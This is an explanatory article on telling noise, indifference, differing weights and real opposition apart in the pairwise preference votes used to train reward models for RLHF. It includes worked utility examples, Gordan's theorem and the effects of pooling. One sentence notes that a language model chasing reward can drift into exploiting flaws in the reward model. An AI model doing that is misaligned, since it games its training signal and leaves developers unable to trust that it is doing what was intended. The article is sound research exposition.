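# Telling indifference apart from opposition in pairwise preference data

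## Split votes and what can cause them

Pairwise preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt people judged better. Developers of large language models collect many of these choices and train on them, because much of what makes a response good is hard to write down as a rule. Someone who could not say what makes a good explanation of why the sky is blue can usually still pick the better of two.

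When annotators (the people who do the judging) split between two responses, the developer must work out why. The annotators may want opposite things, so that any choice lets somebody down. They may want the same things in different proportions, in which case a third response could suit everyone better than either of the first two. Or somebody may have misread a sentence, or nobody may have had a strong preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found diverging choices on more than 30% of the pairs across two public datasets, and traced most of them to something other than annotator error.

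### From comparisons to a reward model

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The first is that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the second is that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Most annotators would agree on which answer is better.

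Annotators' answer options vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one response. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, includes a tie button. Much of the paid work goes through data vendors, whose annotators follow long written instructions from the developer. Most of the detail in these answers is lost before training. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, nearly everyone trains on a binary record of one chosen and one rejected response. When several annotators have judged the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice.

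To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation".

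A reward model extends such scores to responses that nobody has compared. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that it is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each recorded choice, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen response leads by 3, the loss is about 0.05. If it trails by 3, the loss is about 3.05, and training pushes the two scores towards the reverse order. If one annotator chose A and another chose B, the two losses push the scores in opposite directions, and for that pair alone their sum is smallest when the scores are equal.

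Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole procedure in which these scores guide a language model. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example responses, then train the reward model on comparisons, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The last stage maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

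where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities over responses have shifted, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a language model in pursuit of reward can drift into responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap in scores can move a lot of probability from one response to another, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out. An error in reading a split vote can therefore grow in the final stage.

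The formula uses the same reward, r, for every annotator. On the usual reading, annotators all judge by the same standard of quality and sometimes make mistakes, so conflicting votes are noisy measurements of one truth. Halpern and colleagues argue that where annotators really disagree, fitting a single reward combines their preferences, with a built-in trade-off between them, and is no longer measurement. Telling error from real disagreement requires some account of how annotators arrive at their votes.

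### Attributes, weights and utility

An attribute is a property of a response that a person can judge separately from its overall merit: accuracy, say, or brevity, or whether the response does what the user asked. An annotator's weight on an attribute is how much that annotator cares about it. The weight is positive if more of the attribute is better, negative if less is better, and zero if it makes no difference. An annotator's utility for a response is then the weighted sum of its attributes:

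u(A) = w₁ × (first attribute of A) + w₂ × (second attribute of A) + …

The rule comes from the study of consumer and other choices, where *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) expresses the difference in utility between two options as the weighted sum of their differences on each attribute. Its weights lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot represent two people who want opposite things on the same attribute. Preferences over chatbot responses require negative weights too. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate criteria for a response from −10 to 10, where the sign meant "do this" or "avoid this" and the size showed how much they cared.

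Real judgments are more complicated than a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) tested this model on peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference where reviewers score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall rating. A strictly linear rule predicted the overall ratings worse than every more flexible rule in the comparison, and the effect of a better score on one criterion depended a good deal on the other scores. The weighted sum is still the simplest model for describing the difference between wanting the same things and wanting opposite things.

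### When the annotators want the same

Two annotators with identical weights who both get more utility from A can still vote differently because one of them is tired, skims the longer response, or has so slight a preference that their vote could go either way on the day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers that draw on a user's personal history, gives an idea of how large this noise is. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

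Ten people is a small sample, and some may have changed their minds in three days. But a rough calculation shows how often such inconsistency would split votes. Ignoring ties, an annotator who picks the preferred response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, repeats the earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such annotators with the same preferences would split on 32% of pairs.

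Collecting more votes corrects for noise. A majority of nine such annotators would pick the shared favourite about 98% of the time, so the developer can reasonably train on the majority's choice. If the vote stays even as the number of annotators grows, mistakes by annotators who share a favourite no longer explain the split.

Votes may split because annotators are indifferent, meaning that the two responses give them equal or nearly equal utility. This can happen when the responses differ only on an attribute to which the annotator gives zero weight, or when a gain on one attribute cancels a loss on another. An indifferent annotator who must choose will do so more or less at random. When people may decline to choose, many do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 usable judgments were ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared research ideas and gave exactly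 the same answer only 44.0% of the time, but they contradicted each other only 10.0% of the time. In most of their mismatches, one person chose a tie and the other had a preference. A forced choice would have turned some of those mismatches into apparent conflicts.

Indifference is the easiest case for a developer. Either response will do, so collecting more votes wastes money, and the developer can choose on other grounds, such as the cost of producing a longer response. The developer does need to check that annotators who answer "about the same" are indifferent, because an annotator with strong reasons for both responses may give the same answer. A follow-up question is worthwhile for annotators who are torn, since they may care a great deal about what happens next.

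### When the annotators want different things

Ana and Ben compare two answers to a factual question. Each answer has a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for brevity. Answer A is accurate but long, at (0.9, 0.3), and answer B is shorter but less accurate, at (0.5, 0.8). Ana's weights are (0.8, 0.2), so her utility is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 for A and 0.56 for B, and she votes for A. Ben's weights are (0.3, 0.7), so his utility is 0.48 for A and 0.71 for B, and he votes for B.

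Ana and Ben both like accuracy and brevity, but they weight them differently. A scores 0.4 higher than B on accuracy and 0.5 lower on brevity. For Ana, the gain in accuracy adds 0.32 to A's utility relative to B's, and the loss in brevity subtracts 0.10. For Ben, the corresponding amounts are 0.12 and 0.35. Neither would object to an answer C at (0.9, 0.8), which is as accurate as A and as short as B. C's utility is 0.88 for Ana and 0.83 for Ben, higher in each case than that of the response they voted for.

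Cara and Dan judge two responses to a more delicate request, and they care about compliance (doing what the user asked) and clarity. One response complies, at (1, 0.5), and the other is an equally clear refusal, at (0, 0.5). Cara's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and Dan's are (−0.8, 0.2). Cara thinks the user should get help, while Dan objects to the first response because it helps. This is opposition, because their weights on compliance have opposite signs.

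| Response | Attributes | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | accuracy 0.9, brevity 0.3 | Ana 0.78, Ben 0.48 |
| B | accuracy 0.5, brevity 0.8 | Ana 0.56, Ben 0.71 |
| C | accuracy 0.9, brevity 0.8 | Ana 0.88, Ben 0.83 |
| Compliant response | compliance 1, clarity 0.5 | Cara 0.90, Dan −0.70 |
| Refusal | compliance 0, clarity 0.5 | Cara 0.10, Dan 0.10 |

A compromise response that half complies, at (0.5, 0.5), gives Cara 0.50 and Dan −0.30, so each would rather have their own first choice. Better writing helps a little because both value clarity, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement. Whether any response can please both members of a pair depends on their weights and on which responses a model can produce.

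Both examples resemble cases in real data. Zhang and colleagues show a split over two responses about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. They show another over a video game about overthrowing the US government, where one response refused and the other joined in enthusiastically. They label these cases "verbosity" and "comply vs. refuse", but the labels alone don't identify the cause of the split. Two people who split over length may both want brevity and disagree about how much to give up for it, like Ana and Ben, or one may enjoy long answers for their own sake.

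*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that people can disagree about which response is better while agreeing about the responses' attributes. Seven people judged 21 response pairs on which AI judges had disagreed. Any two of the seven agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on questions about single attributes, such as which response was more specific. The AI judges behaved similarly. Nineteen of them split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the second plan more specific and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. The set of human cases is small, and the researchers chose the cases because they were disputed. The results also don't establish the sign of the weights people put on attributes, since Cara and Dan would agree perfectly about which response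 complies. But the results make it less likely, for these cases, that the annotators disagreed simply because they read the responses differently.

When a split comes from a difference in weights, the developer's best option is to look for a response like C and train towards it instead of A or B. If the model can't produce such a response, the developer can still adjust the balance between accuracy and brevity for each user.

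Better writing won't resolve opposition, but the developer can either set a policy and state it openly or let users have different behaviour within limits. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank responses to contentious prompts, compared their rankings with its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), and reviewed proposed changes internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also acknowledged that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggested personalisation as a complement to shared defaults.

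In both examples, the usual record contains one vote for each response. Averaging each pair's weights makes matters worse because it hides the disagreement. Ana's and Ben's average weights are (0.55, 0.45), which give A 0.63 and B 0.635, a near tie. Cara's and Dan's average weights are (0, 0.2), the weights of a person who does not care about compliance at all, and the two responses tie exactly at 0.10. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in anonymous forced votes is equally compatible with noise, lasting disagreement and hidden answers such as ties. They match noise with averaging, lasting disagreement with personalising, and hidden answers with asking further and withholding a verdict. Both pairs fall into their category of lasting disagreement. A developer who personalised for both would maintain two behaviours for Ana and Ben when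 C would have served them better than either.

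## When one response can satisfy both annotators

Negotiation researchers have long studied a problem similar to the split vote. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's 1965 book, *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, distinguished distributive from integrative bargaining. In distributive bargaining, according to an MIT Sloan article on the book, one side can gain only at the other's expense. In integrative bargaining, the two sides look for an agreement that is better for both.

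Two sides can want opposite things on every issue and still both gain. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, describe a union and management bargaining over salary and the number of widgets workers must make before they earn a bonus. The union wants a high salary and a low number of widgets, and management wants the reverse. Suppose the union's weights are 0.8 on salary and −0.2 on the number of widgets, while management's are −0.3 and 0.7. If both quantities rise by one unit, the union gains 0.6 and management gains 0.4, because each side has given way on the issue it cares less about. Raiffa writes in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) that "differences beget joint gains" among business partners who share financial risks.

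Two annotators whose weights on a feature have opposite signs may therefore both prefer a new response to the current one. Whether such a response exists depends on all their weights together and on what the model can write.

### Changes that help everyone

Write w for an annotator's list of weights and d for the change in each attribute between one response and another. The annotator's utility then changes by

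w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

A change helps everyone if this sum is positive for every annotator. Border's *Inequalities and alternatives* (2020) presents Gordan's theorem, from 1873, as a pair of alternatives, exactly one of which is true. Either some change d raises every annotator's utility, or some weighted average of the annotators' weight vectors equals zero, where the shares in the average are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the vectors, which is the line segment between them for two annotators and a triangle for three. A change that helps everyone therefore exists exactly when zero lies outside the hull.

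If some average of the weight vectors is zero, then the same average of the annotators' gains is zero for any change, so the gains can't all be positive. If no average is zero, Zhao (2026), in *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting*, takes the point h of the hull nearest to zero and uses it as the direction of change. Since h is the nearest point, moving from it towards any annotator's vector w can't get closer to zero. Therefore w · h is at least h · h, which is positive, so every annotator gains.

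For Ana and Ben, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5), which means increasing accuracy and brevity equally. For Cara and Dan, it is (0, 0.2), which means increasing clarity without changing compliance. This is also the average of Cara's and Dan's weights. The average doesn't describe either of them, but changing the response in that direction improves it for both.

The proof is more direct when there are only two annotators. If a and b are their weight vectors scaled to length 1, the change d = a + b gives each annotator a gain proportional to 1 + a · b. The product a · b is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which equals −1 only when they point in exactly opposite directions, so both annotators gain at any other angle. If the vectors are exact opposites, any change that helps one annotator hurts the other.

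When responses vary on several attributes, two people who weigh those attributes in even slightly different proportions are not exactly opposed. With only one attribute, any two people who want opposite changes are exact opposites, so a developer who measures only compliance will see every opposition as total. Similarly, in bargaining, the fixed-pie view that the parties can only divide a set amount between them is correct when they negotiate over one issue that matters equally to both (Pietroni et al., 2008).

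The angle between two people's weight vectors also determines how wide a range of directions helps both of them. With two attributes, that range is 180° minus the angle. Ana's and Ben's vectors are 53° apart, so 127° of directions help both. Cara's and Dan's are 152° apart, which leaves 28°. Kersten and Noronha call exact opposites "strict opposition" and any angle above 90° "strong opposition", so Cara and Dan are in strong but not strict opposition.

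Three people can lack a shared direction even if no two are exact opposites. Suppose Eli, Fay and Gus judge responses on humour and technical detail, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) respectively.

| People | Change in humour | Change in technical detail | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli and Fay | +1 | +1 | Eli 1, Fay 1 |
| Eli and Gus | +1 | −2 | Eli 1, Gus 1 |
| Fay and Gus | −2 | +1 | Fay 1, Gus 1 |

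For each pair of annotators, some change benefits both. No change benefits all three, because their weight vectors sum to zero, which means their gains from any change also sum to zero. If Eli and Fay both gain, Gus loses as much as they gain combined. Checking every pair can therefore turn up a shared direction each time even when the group has none. Adding annotators can only shrink the set of directions that help everyone, while adding an attribute that the model can vary separately can only enlarge it.

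Gordan's theorem is about changes that make everybody better off. A Pareto improvement only has to make somebody better off by their own lights and nobody worse off. No Pareto improvement exists exactly when zero is an average of the annotators' vectors in which every annotator has a positive share. This follows from a theorem that Stiemke proved in 1915, which Border also sets out. Suppose two people are exact opposites about humour and a third cares only about clarity. No change helps all three, because zero is the midpoint between the first two vectors. But clearer writing would still help the third person without making the others worse off.

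### A response that beats both favourites

A shared direction starts from one response, but Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B. Ben would welcome an improved version of A but might still like B more. To end their disagreement, a third response has to satisfy Ana at least as well as A does and Ben at least as well as B does. A response dominates both responses in a pair when every annotator likes it at least as much as their favourite of the two and at least one annotator likes it more.

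Ana's favourite, response A, scores 0.78 on her weights, and Ben's favourite, response B, scores 0.71 on his. Response C, with the accuracy of A and the brevity of B, scores 0.88 for Ana and 0.83 for Ben. A response could be worse than C and still satisfy both. One with accuracy 0.81 and brevity 0.67 would be less accurate than A and longer than B, but it would score 0.782 for Ana and 0.712 for Ben, so on these weights each would still choose it over the response they voted for. Ana would give up a little accuracy for a large gain in brevity, and Ben would give up a little brevity for a large gain in accuracy.

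If attributes had no upper limit, a shared direction would always lead to such a response eventually, since the developer could keep going until everyone had passed their mark. Real attributes do have limits. Cara's favourite gives her 0.90 and Dan's gives him 0.10, so a third response with compliance x and clarity y must meet two conditions:

0.8x + 0.2y ≥ 0.90 (Cara)

−0.8x + 0.2y ≥ 0.10 (Dan)

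Adding the two inequalities removes x and leaves 0.4y ≥ 1.00, so clarity must be at least 2.5. The scale ends at 1, so no response dominates both. Even with perfect clarity, a response that keeps Cara at exactly 0.90 puts Dan at −0.50.

Cara and Dan give clarity too little weight for one response to satisfy them both. If each gave it a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, Cara's favourite response would be worth 1.3 to her and Dan's would be worth 0.5 to him. Both would then prefer a perfectly clear response that half complied, which would be worth 1.4 to Cara and 0.6 to Dan. Real annotators may not have such preferences. In the weighted sum, enough clarity can make up for any amount of unwanted help, but a person who objects to a response on moral grounds may reject it however clear it is.

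A response halfway between A and B leaves both Ana and Ben worse off than with their favourites. The midpoint is (0.7, 0.55), which gives Ana 0.67 and Ben 0.595. This happens every time with linear utilities, because an annotator's value for a blend is the same blend of their values for the two original responses, so it can't exceed the higher one. Replacing A with the midpoint helps Ben and hurts Ana, and replacing B with it does the reverse. The midpoint may be a fair compromise, but it is not a Pareto improvement on either response. A Pareto improvement has to be better than a mixture of the two.

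### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable responses on which no Pareto improvement is possible. Kersten and Noronha show that when two parties have linear utilities and are exact opposites, every achievable option is on the frontier, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Otherwise, with utilities still linear, every option in the interior of the achievable set can be improved for both, so the frontier lies on the boundary. For annotators like Ana and Ben, the model's capabilities determine that boundary.

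Suppose that accuracy and brevity can each reach 1 but that the model can't get their sum above 1.7. Response C is then already on the frontier. A response at (1.0, 0.7) gives Ana 0.94 and Ben 0.79, and one at (0.7, 1.0) gives Ana 0.76 and Ben 0.91. Asked to choose between these two, Ana and Ben would disagree again. A response that suited each annotator at least as well as their favorite of the two would need accuracy of about 0.95 and brevity of about 0.89, and their sum of about 1.84 is over the limit.

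People who differ only in weights can face a real trade-off. When the responses are mediocre, a better one can benefit both Ana and Ben. Once the model has reached its limit, or frontier, any further accuracy for Ana means less brevity for Ben, even though neither person's preferences have changed. A developer who knows that two people differ in weights therefore also needs to know how far the current responses are from the frontier. A more capable model may move the frontier outward and make it possible to help both. Algorithms that train on several rewards can search for frontier responses, but choosing among them requires deciding how much each person's preferences should count.

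Negotiators often settle for deals that could be much better for both sides because they expect a conflict that doesn't exist. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies in which most participants initially assumed that the other side's interests were completely opposed to their own. Participants did most of their learning about the other side in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation in which Thompson had pairs negotiate over eight issues, including two on which both sides wanted the same outcome. 39% of the pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of those two issues, and people who did agree on it often believed they had beaten the other side.

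Carnegie Mellon University reports that the fixed-pie belief was stronger in two-person negotiations than in larger groups. In the linear geometry, however, the risk of finding no direction that suits everyone is higher in larger groups, because two people nearly always share a direction and each additional person can only narrow the choice.

Annotators don't bargain with each other and have little reason to guard their interests, so the rates from these experiments don't apply to preference data. But a developer who reads every split vote as a clash of values makes the same mistake as the negotiators, and will stop looking for a response like C.

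The opposite mistake is to trust the calculation too much. In Kersten and Noronha's stylised wage dispute, an analyst calculates from the management's preferences that other deals would be better for both sides than the one they reached. The managers can't say whether their trade-off between widgets and salary really is the 2.7 he calculated. When he asks them to rank concrete proposals, they put one clearly above the existing deal, but the existing deal stands after similar discussions with the union. Annotators' weights are unlikely to be more precise than the managers'. Ana and Ben gain only an estimated 0.002 from the response at (0.81, 0.67), and a developer could conclude almost nothing from that until the two of them had seen the response.

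### Preferred amounts

Giving an attribute a weight assumes that more of it is always better or always worse. Length rarely works that way, because most readers can find an answer either too short or too long. It is more natural to describe each reader by a preferred length and let utility fall as a response gets longer or shorter than that.

Suppose Hana's ideal answer to a question has 150 words, Ivan's has 250, and both care only about length. Below 150 words both want more, above 250 both want less, and between 150 and 250 they are in opposition. Now suppose they compare responses of 53 and 356 words, the lengths of the necklace responses in Zhang and colleagues' data. The short response is 97 words from Hana's ideal and the long one is 206 words from it, so she votes for the short one. For Ivan the differences are 197 and 106 words, so he votes for the long one.

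A 200-word response misses each ideal by 50 words and dominates both original responses. A compromise length fails when utilities are linear, but it works here because one original response was shorter than both ideals and the other was longer than both. No compromise would work if the ideals were 100 and 300 words. Hana would find only lengths from 53 to 147 words at least as good as her favourite, and Ivan only lengths from 244 to 356, so no single length would suit them both.

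A developer who fitted a linear weight on length to the original pair of votes would get a negative weight for Hana and a positive one for Ivan. With only one attribute, that makes them exact opposites, and the developer would wrongly conclude that no length could please both. Kersten and Noronha warn of this problem in negotiations, where the degree of opposition can vary from one possible offer to another and a linear approximation can hide the change. Asking annotators whether each response was too long, too short or about right would avoid the error. Hana and Ivan would both call the 53-word response too short and the 356-word response too long.

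Gordan's theorem still applies to curved utilities if each weight is replaced by a slope, the rate at which the annotator's utility changes with the attribute at the current response. The result then covers only small changes from that response. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) gives a condition under which, if no small change helps everyone, no large change does either. Translated from costs to utilities, the condition requires smooth utilities with no separate peaks and with gains that never accelerate, as when utility falls with the square of the distance from an ideal. With other preferences, a developer who tries only small edits can be misled. For example, a reader might like a one-line answer or a full tutorial but dislike everything in between, so a small edit could look worse even though a complete rewrite would please everyone.

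Sometimes a developer can offer a new option, a response that answers the question in its first 40 words and gives the details below. This layout separates the number of words before the answer from the amount of detail available. If Hana prefers short responses because she wants the answer quickly, and Ivan prefers long ones because he wants the reasoning, this response satisfies both. If Hana dislikes seeing a screen full of text, it helps her little. A developer can't tell from the votes on the original pair which reason Hana has.

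### When one annotator is torn

Conflicting considerations can also pull a single annotator both ways. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who judges by several priorities, each with its own authority and weight. Most of their examples are high-stakes choices such as the trolley problem. A person may be unable to choose between sparing their mother and sparing 1,000 strangers because two strong priorities conflict, or between an old sandwich and a plastic bag because none of their priorities applies.

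To keep those reasons apart, Flanigan and Si tally the evidence for each side separately. Each priority that favours the first option adds its weight, multiplied by how strongly it favours that option, to a total s⁺. Each priority that favours the second option adds to a total s⁻ in the same way. Two quantities follow:

valence = s⁺ + s⁻

decisiveness = s⁺ − s⁻

Valence measures how much is at stake for the person, and decisiveness measures how far the evidence leans to one side. If valence falls below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If valence is high enough but decisiveness is less than a set fraction of valence, the person is in inner conflict. Otherwise the person prefers the side with more evidence. Because the second threshold rises with valence, a lean that produces a preference on a minor question may leave the person in conflict on a major one.

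Suppose both thresholds are 0.25 and Jo weights helpfulness and caution at 0.5 each. She first compares two near-identical paraphrases, and the first is better by 0.1 on helpfulness. Next she compares an answer that gives the dose of a medicine with one that refers the user to a pharmacist. The dose is better by 0.9 on helpfulness, and the referral is better by 0.8 on caution. In a third comparison the medicine is mild, so the referral is better by only 0.2 on caution.

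| Comparison | For the first | For the second | Valence | Decisiveness | Jo's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paraphrases | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifferent |
| Dose or referral | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Inner conflict |
| Dose or referral, mild medicine | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Prefers the dose |

Decisiveness is 0.05 in both of the first two comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model would give Jo the same chance of choosing the first response in each. Flanigan and Si prove that this model and its close relatives are a special case of theirs, in which both thresholds are zero and each priority's evaluation of one question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. With zero thresholds, a person always leans one way, and any hesitation is noise. Real people's thresholds have to be measured. Flanigan and Si used simulations to examine what a learner gains when people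 can report their indecision.

A third response may satisfy both of Jo's priorities, as it may satisfy both Ana and Ben. For Jo, it might be an answer that gave the dose along with clear warnings about who should not take it. Writing that answer would be worth a developer's effort, while writing a third paraphrase would not. Where no such response exists, Jo's case differs from a dispute between two people. Flanigan and Si point out that a conflict between people calls for a fair rule from outside, whereas a conflict within one person calls for finding out how that person would want to settle it.

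They also suggest building such a model for each participant and then combining the models, which would show where people have conflicting priorities and where they are flexible. The order of those steps matters. With thresholds of 0.25, Ana clearly prefers A, with tallies of 0.32 for A and 0.10 for B, and Ben clearly prefers B, with tallies of 0.12 and 0.35. Averaging their weights before tallying the evidence gives 0.22 for A and 0.225 for B, which looks like the profile of one person in inner conflict.

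## What a binary vote leaves out

A bitterly divided population can produce the same votes as one that doesn't care. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose half the annotators have weights w and the other half have −w, so the two halves want opposite changes in every attribute. If two responses differ by d, the Bradley-Terry model gives the first one a share of the vote equal to

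½σ(w · d) + ½σ(−w · d) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The vote splits evenly on every pair, for every prompt. Annotators whose weights are all zero also split evenly, since σ(0) = ½.

Doubling w leaves the shares unchanged, so the votes don't show how strongly people feel. Recruiting more annotators only gives a more precise estimate of the 50%. The proof applies when the developer can't link an annotator's votes, because each person votes once or the records carry no names. Under mild conditions, having each person choose once among three responses would be enough to tell the two populations apart.

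Few real populations split entirely into equal groups with opposite weights, but the argument also applies to any part that does. If 20% of annotators have weights w and another 20% have −w, those 40% affect the vote shares exactly as they would if they voted by coin toss.

### What the votes fix and what they leave open

The lemma depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Saravanan and colleagues do without it and consider one pair at a time. In their model, an annotator's true answer is +1 for the first response, −1 for the second, or 0 for anything other than a choice, such as a tie or a refusal to compare. The answer can vary from one occasion to the next. Write m for an annotator's average answer and a for the chance that the answer is 0. Three quantities describe the population:

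μ = the average of m (the overall lean)

τ = the variance of m across annotators (persistent disagreement)

α = the average of a (the share of non-binary answers)

In a forced choice, people whose true answer is 0 must still pick a side, and Saravanan and colleagues assume that they toss a fair coin. The first response then wins a share of (1 + μ)/2. Since τ and α don't appear in this formula, the votes reveal μ and say only that the other two lie somewhere in the region

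α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits hold because an annotator's average answer, m, can't be further from zero than 1 − a, the chance of a definite choice. Averaging over annotators gives the first limit. Since m² is never larger than |m|, the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. That average equals τ + μ², which gives the second limit. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for each point in the region, so no analysis of the same votes could shrink the region.

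When the vote is even, μ = 0 and the region is a triangle in which τ + α ≤ 1. Its three corners correspond to very different populations.

| Population | What annotators do | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Everyone makes a definite choice, but it changes at random | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting split | Half always choose the first response, half the second | 1 | 0 |
| No binary answer | Nobody has a choice to report, and everyone tosses a coin | 0 | 1 |

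A lopsided vote is also ambiguous. If 70% choose the first response, μ = 0.4. It could be that 70% of annotators always prefer it and 30% always prefer the other, which makes τ 0.84 and α zero, or that 40% always prefer it and 60% don't mind, which makes τ 0.24 and α 0.6. If the developer trains towards the first response, 30% of the first population loses out, while nobody in the second objects.

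For any two populations with the same μ, a test that uses only these votes must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Saravanan and colleagues also simulated three groups of questions, which called for averaging out noise, personalising or asking further, with the same range of μ in each group. Even with 512 votes per question, a rule based on the votes alone did about as well as guessing.

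It is optimistic to assume that indifferent annotators choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer the first response, 30% prefer the second and 40% are indifferent, but three-quarters of the indifferent ones pick the first response because they see it first. The first response then wins 60% of the vote, and the developer gets even μ wrong. Shuffling the order would remove this bias, but not a tendency among indifferent annotators to pick the longer response.

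### One τ, two kinds of disagreement

Asking the same annotators again would reveal τ, and letting people decline to choose would reveal α. But a developer who knew μ, τ and α still couldn't distinguish Ana and Ben from Cara and Dan, because both pairs have μ = 0, τ = 1 and α = 0 if each person always votes for their favourite. Saravanan and colleagues note that persistent disagreement may reflect lasting differences in values or differences in how annotators interpret the task.

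A vote on one pair depends on an annotator's weights only through the gap in utility, w · d. For Ben, the gap between A and B is −0.23. For a person with weights (−0.2, 0.3), who prefers less accurate answers, it is 0.4 × (−0.2) − 0.5 × 0.3, which is also −0.23. This person therefore votes for B over A just as firmly as Ben does. But Ben prefers the accurate and brief response C to B, while the other person prefers B, with a utility of 0.14, to C, with a utility of 0.06.

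Votes on other pairs could separate indifference from opposition, so what a developer can learn depends on which pairs the data contain and how training combines the votes.

### When pooling does harm

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's votes. This can work well when people differ only in their weights. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study a linear reward model, assuming that the differences between responses are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the annotators' weights in which everyone has a positive share. Any such average of Ana's (0.8, 0.2) and Ben's (0.3, 0.7) is positive on both attributes, so the pooled model scores C above A and B. Training moves towards C, which both of them prefer, even though the developer never found out why they disagreed.

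Pooling works less well for Cara and Dan. If compliance and clarity vary independently across the pairs, both annotators count equally in the average and the pooled weights are proportional to (0, 0.2), so the reward model represents their opposition as indifference. A compliant response and an equally clear refusal then earn the same reward, so training keeps the starting model's balance between them, which nobody chose.

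When annotators are unevenly divided over an attribute, the pooled result looks like mild interest in it. If 60% of annotators are like Cara and 40% are like Dan, the pooled weights on compliance and clarity are proportional to 0.16 and 0.2. Compliance appears to matter slightly less than clarity, although every annotator weights it four times as heavily.

The vote shares might give the developer a clue. Suppose Cara's and Dan's weights are ten times as large. If one response is clearer than the other by a full point, it gets 88% of the vote when the two comply equally, but 50% when it complies and the other refuses. A reward model with no weight on compliance predicts the same share in both cases, so the developer could notice the poor fit. But people who felt torn between help and refusal, and tossed a coin whenever they had to choose, would produce the same pattern. With the original weights,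 the shares are 55.0% and 54.3%, and it would take tens of thousands of votes to detect the difference.

If the data contain only one kind of trade-off, the votes may not be enough to determine even the signs of the weights, even when everyone shares the same weights. Suppose every pair trades accuracy for brevity at the same rate as A and B, 0.4 for 0.5. The votes then depend only on 0.4 × (accuracy weight) − 0.5 × (brevity weight), which is −0.005 for the average of Ana and Ben. Very different weights, including ones with opposite signs, can give the same value.

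| Pooled weights (accuracy, brevity) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.855 |
| (−0.005, 0.006) | −0.0027 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |
| (−0.45, −0.35) | −0.510 | −0.505 | −0.685 |

All three models fit the data equally well, but C comes first in one, second in another and last in the third. A training procedure that favours small weights would produce the middle row, which has a negative weight on accuracy even though Ana and Ben both like accuracy. Pairs that trade accuracy for brevity at different rates would narrow the possibilities if utility is linear. It is safer to include some pairs that differ only in accuracy and some that differ only in brevity.

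### What a fitted reward recovers

Real reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum of two attributes. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe that comparison data contain one piece of preference information for each pair, the share of votes for each side. They prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the actual ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over pairs, with more frequent pairs given more weight.

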